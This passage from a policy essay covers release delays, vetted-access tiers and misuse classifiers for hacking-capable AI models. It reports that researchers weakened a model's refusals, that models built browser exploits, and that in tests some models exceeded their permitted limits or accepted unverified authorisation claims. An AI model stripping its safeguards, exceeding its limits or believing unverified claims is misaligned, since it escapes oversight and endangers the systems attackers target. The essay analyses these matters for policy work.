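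This changed within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model.

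In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Judging by this test, the ability that Anthropic had restricted in April was available to anyone less than five months later. The researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals without losing most of its normal abilities. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

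The broader index that Barry used shows a lag of six or seven months, which puts GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at building browser attacks, which ExploitBench measures, while remaining weaker at other parts of hacking. Anthropic's forecast was therefore too cautious for one important ability, but may have been about right for the whole set of hacking abilities.

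The months since then provide some evidence on whether the delay was needed. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He saw little sign of unusual damage even though GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month. Later that month there were several serious hacks and a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He still expects an expensive and turbulent period rather than a collapse.

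But Lambert's comparison has a problem, because defenders had already spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and similar models when GLM-5.3 appeared. If little went wrong in September, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or the repairs may have worked. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what an open release in April would have done. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, since each may describe a flaw that a defender found first.

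### When a delay pays

A simple inequality shows what has to be true for a delay to be worthwhile. Let b be the benefit that people miss each month while they wait, and h the harm that misuse would do each month if the developer released the model now. Some attackers find substitutes, so let k be the share of that harm that the delay really prevents. Finally, let P be the later harm that society avoids because the delay gave it time to prepare. Preparation that would have happened just as soon without the delay doesn't count. A delay of d months pays if:

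> d × k × h + P > d × b

If the monthly benefit b is greater than k × h, the delay has to be shorter than P ÷ (b − k × h).

Suppose a model would bring the people waiting for it $50 million of benefits a month and cause $40 million of harm a month. Delaying its release prevents half of that harm, so each month of delay has a net cost of $30 million. The delay also gives software companies time to make repairs that prevent $90 million of later damage, so it is worthwhile if they finish within three months. If an open-weight model then gives attackers the same help, the delay no longer prevents any of the monthly harm, and the limit falls to 1.8 months. In practice the limit would be even shorter, because attackers could strike before the companies finished, and the repairs would then prevent less damage.

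Without preparation, P is zero and this delay is never worthwhile. A delay could still be worthwhile if the model did more preventable harm than good each month, but the same would be true every later month, so there would never be a good time to release it. In both cases, the argument for a temporary delay, rather than a permanent restriction or none, depends on somebody using the time to prepare.

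The value of preparation also tends to fall as the delay goes on. Companies can repair the most widely used software first, and some old devices will never get an update. In the example, an extra month is worthwhile only if its work prevents at least $30 million of later damage. The first month may easily do this, but the tenth probably won't.

Z.ai's two-week delay did little harm by this standard, because its customers could keep using GLM-5.2. It is less clear how much the delay achieved, because two weeks is long enough to find many flaws but seldom long enough to install the fixes on everyone's computers.

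### What waiting costs

The size of b depends on whether people lose a benefit for good or receive it later. A mathematician who waits three months for a better model can still prove the same theorem, and others lose only three months of using the proof. But if a criminal uses a flaw in a clinic's software to steal patients' records during those three months, releasing the model later won't undo the theft.

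Many losses fall between these. A programmer who would have saved two hours a week never recovers the hours lost during the delay, but the next model may save just as many each week from then on. The programmer also loses only the difference between the delayed model and the best tool already available. Most people who waited for a public model of the Mythos class, for example, could use earlier Claude models in the meantime. The Italian ban on ChatGPT suggests that people who can find an alternative make up some of the loss within days.

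Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most ambitious estimate of the harm from waiting. Bostrom compares the decision of when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to a patient's choice about risky heart surgery. A patient who waits may get a safer operation, but could die of the disease first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

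In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch they would have 1,400, which is what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

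Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as researchers make AI safer. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best in the model. When the initial risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very slow safety research can also be a reason to launch early, since waiting then does little to reduce the risk. Valuing future years less generally makes waiting more attractive, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

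In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it, and then slows down as they solve the easier problems. In many cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best length for the pause depends on the results, so developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

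These conclusions consider only existing people. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online begins by noting that other factors would matter to an overall verdict. His earlier work found that very long delays can be best if future generations also count, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and he thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he turns 65.

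Bostrom's numbers also don't apply directly to access controls, since most of these don't delay medicine in general. His reasoning about pauses is more useful. A developer that withholds a model can similarly decide in advance what would end the delay, such as repairs to the most important software, rather than fix its length in weeks.

Bostrom also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The same groups probably have more reason to want early access. The officials and executives who decide on a delay tend to have good security teams and good doctors, so they may underestimate b.

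### Whether governments have used the time

Companies seem to have used the months since April better than governments have. By June, the organisations in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the main bottleneck. More time to search adds little once repairs are the bottleneck. Governments could help with repairs, for instance by paying people to maintain open-source software.

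The United States has a poor record on funding, given the proposed cut to the federal cybersecurity agency's work. The administration's new voluntary testing scheme also doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Officials can still use tests of closed models to see what open ones will be able to do in about half a year, so the scheme may be more useful than that omission suggests. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has sensibly encouraged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences, but each organisation has to pay for this itself.

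Attackers can also study repairs to find the flaws they fix, and Mozilla publishes the code for many Firefox fixes before it sends the update to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 turn such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who only visited a malicious page. Software companies could reduce this risk by sending users fixes sooner after publishing the code, even if nobody delayed another model.

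The Wall Street Journal reported in October that cyberattack responders were under strain. Lambert sees this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are trying to fix things. It may also mean that there are too few of them. One critic, The Next Web reports, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. A delay of a few months therefore helps a browser company far more than it helps a hospital, unless someone else fixes the hospital's systems.

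The buffer has already lasted longer in biology. In 2025, Toner thought it had begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help of this kind. She suggested, among other things, expanding measures like the DNA-screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework that had come from it. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan were still calling for investment in screening. Screening burdens honest researchers so little that governments seem to have nothing to gain by waiting.

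## Giving vetted users more access than the public

A developer that delays a model's public release can still give it early to people who seem likely to use it well, such as companies that repair widely used software, while the public uses a weaker or more heavily filtered version. This is called tiered access, and it addresses the complaint that controls keep a capability from good users as well as bad ones. A vetting programme can consider who users are, what they are responsible for and what they have done before, as well as what they ask for.

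In cybersecurity, this strategy is also called differential access. It aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so it includes helping defenders use a capability as well as withholding it from others. A water company, for example, gains nothing from access to a strong model if none of its staff know how to use it.

### Matching capabilities to defenders

Proponents of differential access distinguish three approaches:

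- **Promote access:** the developer spreads a low-risk capability widely, perhaps by publishing the model, and may subsidise defenders who are slow to adopt it.
- **Manage access:** the developer checks users' identity and purpose before giving them a riskier capability, and gives some users more than others.
- **Deny by default:** the developer keeps a very dangerous capability from everyone except a few selected defenders, or in the extreme case from everyone except itself and the government.

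Even under the strictest approach, the developer should find a way for defenders to benefit. Otherwise a hostile state might build or steal a similar model and use it against organisations that have had no chance to prepare. Proponents call this an "offensive overhang".

The choice of approach depends first on the model's ability. AISI's scale for hacking skill runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. One of the levels in between is "apprentice", which means one to three years of professional experience. A model should be rated by its highest score, so one at level 2 in one area and level 5 in another counts as level 5. The scale is only a proxy for danger, because it doesn't measure how many people want to do harm or how easily others could stop them.

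The choice also depends on the defender's maturity (how well it can use the model and keep it secure) and criticality (how much other people depend on what it protects). Apple is high on both. A rural water company is critical but often has little expertise, while an independent researcher may have the expertise but not be responsible for any infrastructure.

The more dangerous a model is, the more mature an organisation's security must be to qualify for access. Schools, clinics and water companies are among the last to qualify because they often can't afford security specialists, which makes it risky to give them a model that criminals want. Proponents of tiered access accept that strict tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. They would reduce it by giving priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and companies that manage security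 for small clients.

### Four ways to share a capability

One form of differential access could be an accelerator for critical infrastructure, which would give security startups and established suppliers early access so that they could build products for electricity companies, for example. Vetting matters less here than test sites and training, because the main obstacle is getting the products built and adopted.

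A scheme for independent security researchers would need more vetting. The model would write a proof-of-concept attack, a small program that proves a flaw is real, for authorised researchers but not for ordinary users. Tens of thousands of people might qualify, and the developer would keep a detailed log of what they did.

A rapid response force would be much smaller. Companies such as Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike would use AI to find flaws in their own products before release, leaving fewer to repair on customers' computers.

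The most restrictive scheme is testing as a service, in which the defender never gets access to the model. The developer or a government agency uses the model to test the defender's systems, imitating a hostile state, and reports the weaknesses it finds. Few people can do this kind of testing, and it takes them weeks or months, so automation could make it available to many more organisations. The defender gets much of the benefit without having an account that a criminal could steal to gain access to the model.

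But the defender has to trust the tester, who needs access to sensitive systems and learns how to break into them. A foreign telephone company might reasonably hesitate to give an American intelligence agency that knowledge. Researchers also can't use such a service to try ideas its operator didn't anticipate. Somebody has to pay for the tests too, and a price that covers their cost may exclude the organisations that need them most.

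### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to a rapid response force. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote that Anthropic was committing up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Zemlin considered free access essential because open-source maintainers have rarely been able to afford the best security tools.

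Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reported that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, bringing the total above 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

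Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, which was closer to testing as a service. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) were serious. The model's reports were therefore usually worth investigating, though more than a third of those checked were minor or mistaken.

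Maintainers fixed the flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them. By 22 May they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, of which 629 had known fixes. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled to almost 4,500.

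The partners' own totals also grew. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scan found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that just over 9,300 patches were released. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7 percent of the flaws were fixed.

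These figures are rough. They come from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the earlier results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and the industry usually allows 90 days for repairs. That justifies hiding individual flaws, but it is a weaker reason for publishing so little about how the partners counted them.

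### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals less restricted versions of its other models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program now has three tiers, and professionals can apply for the one that fits their work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join each tier.

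The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers tasks such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. It is open to security teams that protect their own organisation's systems. Open-source maintainers and individuals with a record of reporting flaws may also qualify. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, but only organisations can apply and a review may take a few weeks. Specialized Access is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

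Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage operations. Without vetted access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34, about as many as it would without safeguards.

A small security team with Defense Access can therefore study an attack, but usually can't rehearse a complete one. The test doesn't show how often the filters interrupt the ordinary defensive work this tier is meant for.

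### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started with a larger group of users when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its models refused fewer requests from people who had passed an automated identity check. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still banned these users from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less security work, to users who passed further checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

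Vetted users still had some requests refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models when OpenAI introduced two new access tiers in August. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, but the models themselves still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models specially trained in cybersecurity.

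OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared access levels on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several flaws into one attack. The general model completed 1.5 percent of them for the public and 2.0 percent for Blue users, while the specialised model completed 95.0 percent for Red users. Blue access therefore adds almost nothing for such requests. It helps more with tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, which the test didn't measure.

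On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its scale. OpenAI first gave it to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as early users.

OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to build attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. This cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which they still have to check.

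| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security teams, maintainers, some individual researchers | Malware analysis, investigation, checking flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | A few organisations, reviewed with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and similar |
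| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outer filters |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations with more advanced work | Specialised cybersecurity models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers at first | OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model |

### Who went without

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were one in a thousand of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, or about one in a hundred of that 200,000.

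Glasswing benefited far more people than these fractions suggest. The 150 organisations that joined in June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Hospitals outside the programme also get the partners' repairs, but they may run old programs that no partner maintains, and they have to configure their own networks.

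Open-source maintainers, already short of time to review AI-generated reports, were worse off than most. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while independent maintainers receive the reports. Anthropic originally committed up to 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source organisations. Members could use the credits to write repairs as well as find flaws, but a maintainer short of time might have preferred money to hire someone. Since October, maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access.

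Small security firms and independent researchers have more ways to get access than they did in April, but mostly to the lower tiers. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their complaint seems fair for advanced testing, since Blue users can complete few of the difficult requests.

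OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations with small budgets. It gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Credit doesn't pay for an engineer to install the repairs, and an organisation that comes to depend on the tools may face a bill when the credit runs out. OpenAI is also running a pilot to train state and local government staff, in partnership with an American information-sharing centre for those governments. Where expertise is scarce, this training may help more than the credit.

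Defenders in poorer countries seem to have had the least access. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over 15 countries. OpenAI's subsidies start in the United States, with "partner countries" to follow. OpenAI has also promised Daybreak Blue at half price to every US government body that verifies its identity, so an American town council has a much easier route to these tools than a health ministry in a non-partner country.

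### Whether wider access would have meant more repairs

Excluding people from Glasswing may have done less harm than critics suppose, because flaws are now being found faster than maintainers can fix them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. If a thousand more researchers had searched the same projects with Mythos Preview, they would mostly have added to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

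But organisations outside the programme may have had enough people to make repairs. Suppose a large Glasswing partner finds 400 flaws a month and can fix 100, so a better search tool would add no repairs. A small software company that finds five flaws a month with older tools, and has time to fix 20, could make up to 15 more repairs with a better tool. If 1,000 such companies are left out, up to 15,000 repairs a month could be lost, even though the partners already find far more flaws than they can fix.

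There is some evidence that companies outside Glasswing had time to fix flaws in their software. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for business customers, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

However, those customers were using a publicly available model, so by being outside Glasswing they missed only the extra flaws that Mythos Preview would have found and that they would have had time to fix. Nobody seems to have measured how many such flaws there were. Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier public model, found less than a tenth as many flaws in one version of Firefox as Mythos Preview found in a later one, so the number could be large for complicated software.

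A strong model can also speed up repairs. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Zemlin reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, called some AI-written patches "pretty good". A maintainer could use the model to check an incoming report, draft a repair and test it. The shortage of repairs is therefore a reason to give maintainers access early.

It also has little bearing on work that doesn't end in a patch. Like Hugging Face in July, a company under attack needs immediate help working out what the intruder did. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access now cover this work, but an organisation that first applies during an attack could wait days for an answer. Approving likely victims in advance would avoid much of that delay with little downside.

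### Impostors and stolen accounts

Vetting has to exclude criminals without excluding too many honest applicants. An identity check confirms who someone is but gives little evidence of what they intend, and an employee of a respectable security company can misuse the company's account. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore combine identity checks with rules about use. Members of Red Team Access may test only systems they have permission to test, and some actions, such as deploying ransomware, stay blocked. OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

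Permission to test a network is difficult to verify remotely. A tester can show a contract from the network's owner, but a criminal can forge one or claim to own the network. A developer could ask the owner to confirm the test independently, perhaps by placing a code on the owner's website. This would slow honest testers slightly but make impersonation much harder.

Real members' accounts are also valuable to thieves, and the risk of theft grows with the number of members. Suppose each member organisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing an account to a criminal. With 200 members, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 percent. With 2,000 it is about 86 percent, and with 200,000 the developer should expect around 200 thefts a year. If the programme were large enough to meet the need Anthropic describes, the developer would have to assume that some attackers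 are using it at any given time.

A large programme can still be worthwhile. The developer can close a stolen account, but can't recall stolen weights, so the harm from a stolen account depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft. Good account security also lowers the chance of theft. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices that a thief can't copy through a fake login page. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved networks by default.

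Developers could further limit the damage from theft by giving defenders a narrower model. A model without knowledge of biology, for example, could still find software flaws but wouldn't help a thief make a pathogen. Researchers haven't yet shown that they can reliably remove such knowledge while keeping the model useful.

Even when a vetted user is honest, the model itself may exceed its permitted limits. In OpenAI's tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. Checking users' identities doesn't reduce this risk, so vetted users also need to keep the model away from systems it could damage.

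### What members have to reveal

The developer has to monitor what members do to catch impostors and thieves. This is unusually sensitive in security work, where a request may contain a client's secret code, personal data from a break-in or a list of unfixed flaws. A log of these requests would be valuable to attackers. Some defenders also can't legally share their customers' data.

In April, OpenAI warned that customers who did not want it to store any of their data might face limits on its more permissive models. Anthropic's programme also requires data retention, but temporarily exempts organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with a system that lets eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic still checks for misuse.

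Technical methods could reduce the conflict between privacy and oversight. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, so a developer might be able to look for suspicious patterns without reading a client's files. The checks could also run in a secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor from which neither side can copy the data. A simpler option is to record when and how much a member uses the model, which would reveal some stolen accounts but probably miss a careful impostor.

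Competition may weaken monitoring. Customers tend to prefer a supplier that keeps less of their data, so a developer that monitors users closely could lose business to one that doesn't. A common minimum standard would reduce that pressure, but defenders who can't accept any logging would then have only open-weight models to use.

### Vetted access in biology

Vetting could also restore access for scientists whose work a biology filter blocks. Hendrycks and colleagues would give virologists capabilities that the public lacks, and Anderljung and Hazell would make exceptions for people who develop antidotes. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three access tiers for AI in general. They would put biological design systems in a higher tier than general systems of similar ability. Users of the top tier would need a legitimate purpose, and their access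 would be recorded and revocable.

The security programmes are only a partial model for vetting virus researchers. A penetration tester works on a particular network, whose owner can give permission. No one can give equivalent permission for research on a virus, so a developer would have to judge the laboratory's purpose and safety. Universities could help, because many already have committees that review hazardous experiments.

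In biology, the benefits are also harder to deliver through a few selected organisations. One browser company can protect hundreds of millions of people with an update, but useful discoveries in biology come from many laboratories, and it is hard to predict which ones. Keeping the programme small would probably lose more of the benefits than it does in cybersecurity.

But mistakes in vetting could do far more harm in biology than in security. Most victims of a break-in eventually recover, whereas an epidemic could kill people around the world. One impostor in 10,000 members might be tolerable in a security programme, but may be too many in a programme that gives detailed help with dangerous viruses. A sensible compromise would be to vet large numbers of scientists for access to help with ordinary biology that filters block by mistake, and to give very few people help with making a pathogen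 more dangerous.

### Who chooses the defenders

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed using clear criteria and automated checks instead. But OpenAI wrote the criteria, and in November it selected the first customers for its most dangerous model. Objective rules make it easier to treat similar applicants alike, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a legitimate defender. OpenAI's approved organisations include defence and law enforcement bodies, which some people would regard as possible attackers.

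Developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools that find and repair flaws, so they may be deciding whether a competitor can use their best models. Early access also helps security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks by letting them improve their products before smaller rivals can. Even a developer acting in good faith will naturally start with large companies it already knows when it is in a hurry.

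Governments could choose who gets access instead, but they have their own interests. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, so an American agency has a say in whether a European grid operator can use the least restricted tier. After the June order that made Anthropic cut off two models, foreign operators have reason to worry that their access depends on American politics. But the government can also tell a company about threats it may not know of, such as which firms have links to hostile intelligence services.

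Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry more authority but are slow and imprecise. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would publish the criteria and certify which tier each system belongs in. Internationally, a standards organisation could do the same.

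An independent body might struggle to review thousands of applicants quickly, and a hospital could suffer an attack while it waits months for approval. The body could instead set the criteria, audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals, while developers handled the applications. An independent penetration tester whom a developer rejected could then appeal to someone other than that developer.

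## Blocking harmful requests while answering the rest

A vetting programme leaves out everyone who doesn't apply or can't qualify. A developer can instead give everyone the model and use a misuse filter to block only dangerous requests. Anthropic does this with its Fable models, and writes that it can offer them to all users because of its safeguards. A perfect filter would meet most of the objection to controls, because no legitimate user would lose an answer. Real filters make mistakes, most of which affect people in a few professions.

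### How a misuse filter works

The main part of a filter is a classifier, an AI system that has learned from examples to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It scores each exchange by how dangerous it seems, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests, which are called false refusals.

Suppose people send 100 dangerous requests about viruses and 10,000 harmless ones. A classifier with a strict threshold might block 98 of the dangerous requests and 2,000 of the harmless ones, while a looser threshold might block 90 and 200. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

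Anthropic starts with a written "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block. It trains the classifier on examples prepared from these rules, so the classifier can be only as precise as the rules and examples.

Checking every exchange with a second AI system also costs money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage system that needed about a fortieth of the computing of a comparable single-stage classifier and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

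Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a hacking filter of this kind. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange as related to hacking, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. This saves money because the separate model, which is the expensive stage, checks few exchanges. If it added 25 percent to the cost of each exchange it checked, but checked only 2 percent of exchanges, it would add 0.5 percent to the total cost.

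Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that filters against biological weapons accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. That is a real expense for a company, but society probably loses much more from the legitimate work the filters block.

### Why a single request reveals so little

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how closely beneficial research can resemble harmful research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request to produce something dangerous would block both kinds of work.

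For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building attacks | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
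| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Even the prohibited class includes techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software to test whether a company would notice. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk class, a legitimate test differs from a break-in in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A request usually contains no reliable evidence of either.

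A user's claim to be authorised shouldn't make a model much more or less likely to help, because anyone can make that claim, including criminals. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of requests from a cyber-defence competition, found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised. The system card describes the opposite tendency in Mythos 5.1, which accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

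Classifiers can also react to text the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. This especially hinders people investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face's staff found in July with other commercial models.

### What account history adds

A harmful project may be recognisable only across many requests, so developers also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. It also uses the records to find harmless requests that were wrongly refused, so the loss of privacy may benefit honest users somewhat.

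According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic's newer monitoring system for businesses analyses a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen an account. Anthropic has already seen misuse through stolen business accounts, which is hard to detect without knowing how the real owner normally behaves. The company doesn't say how long the window is.

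Some firms in regulated industries couldn't use the models while Anthropic insisted on holding their data, because they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped develop the new system. The system leaves the records in the customer's own cloud storage, so more companies can accept the monitoring, though individuals and small firms are less likely to have such storage.

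A user's history can also count in their favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions using "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. This could help a hospital's security team with a long record of ordinary work. However, a new customer has no record to draw on, and a thief who steals the hospital's account would benefit from the hospital's record.

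Developers can run slower, more powerful classifiers after the model has answered, as Anthropic did with earlier models. These reviews cause no false refusals at the time and help developers find misuse and close accounts. But they come too late to stop the first harmful answer, so they work better against harms that build up over many requests than against harms that need only one.

### What Fable 5's users lost at launch

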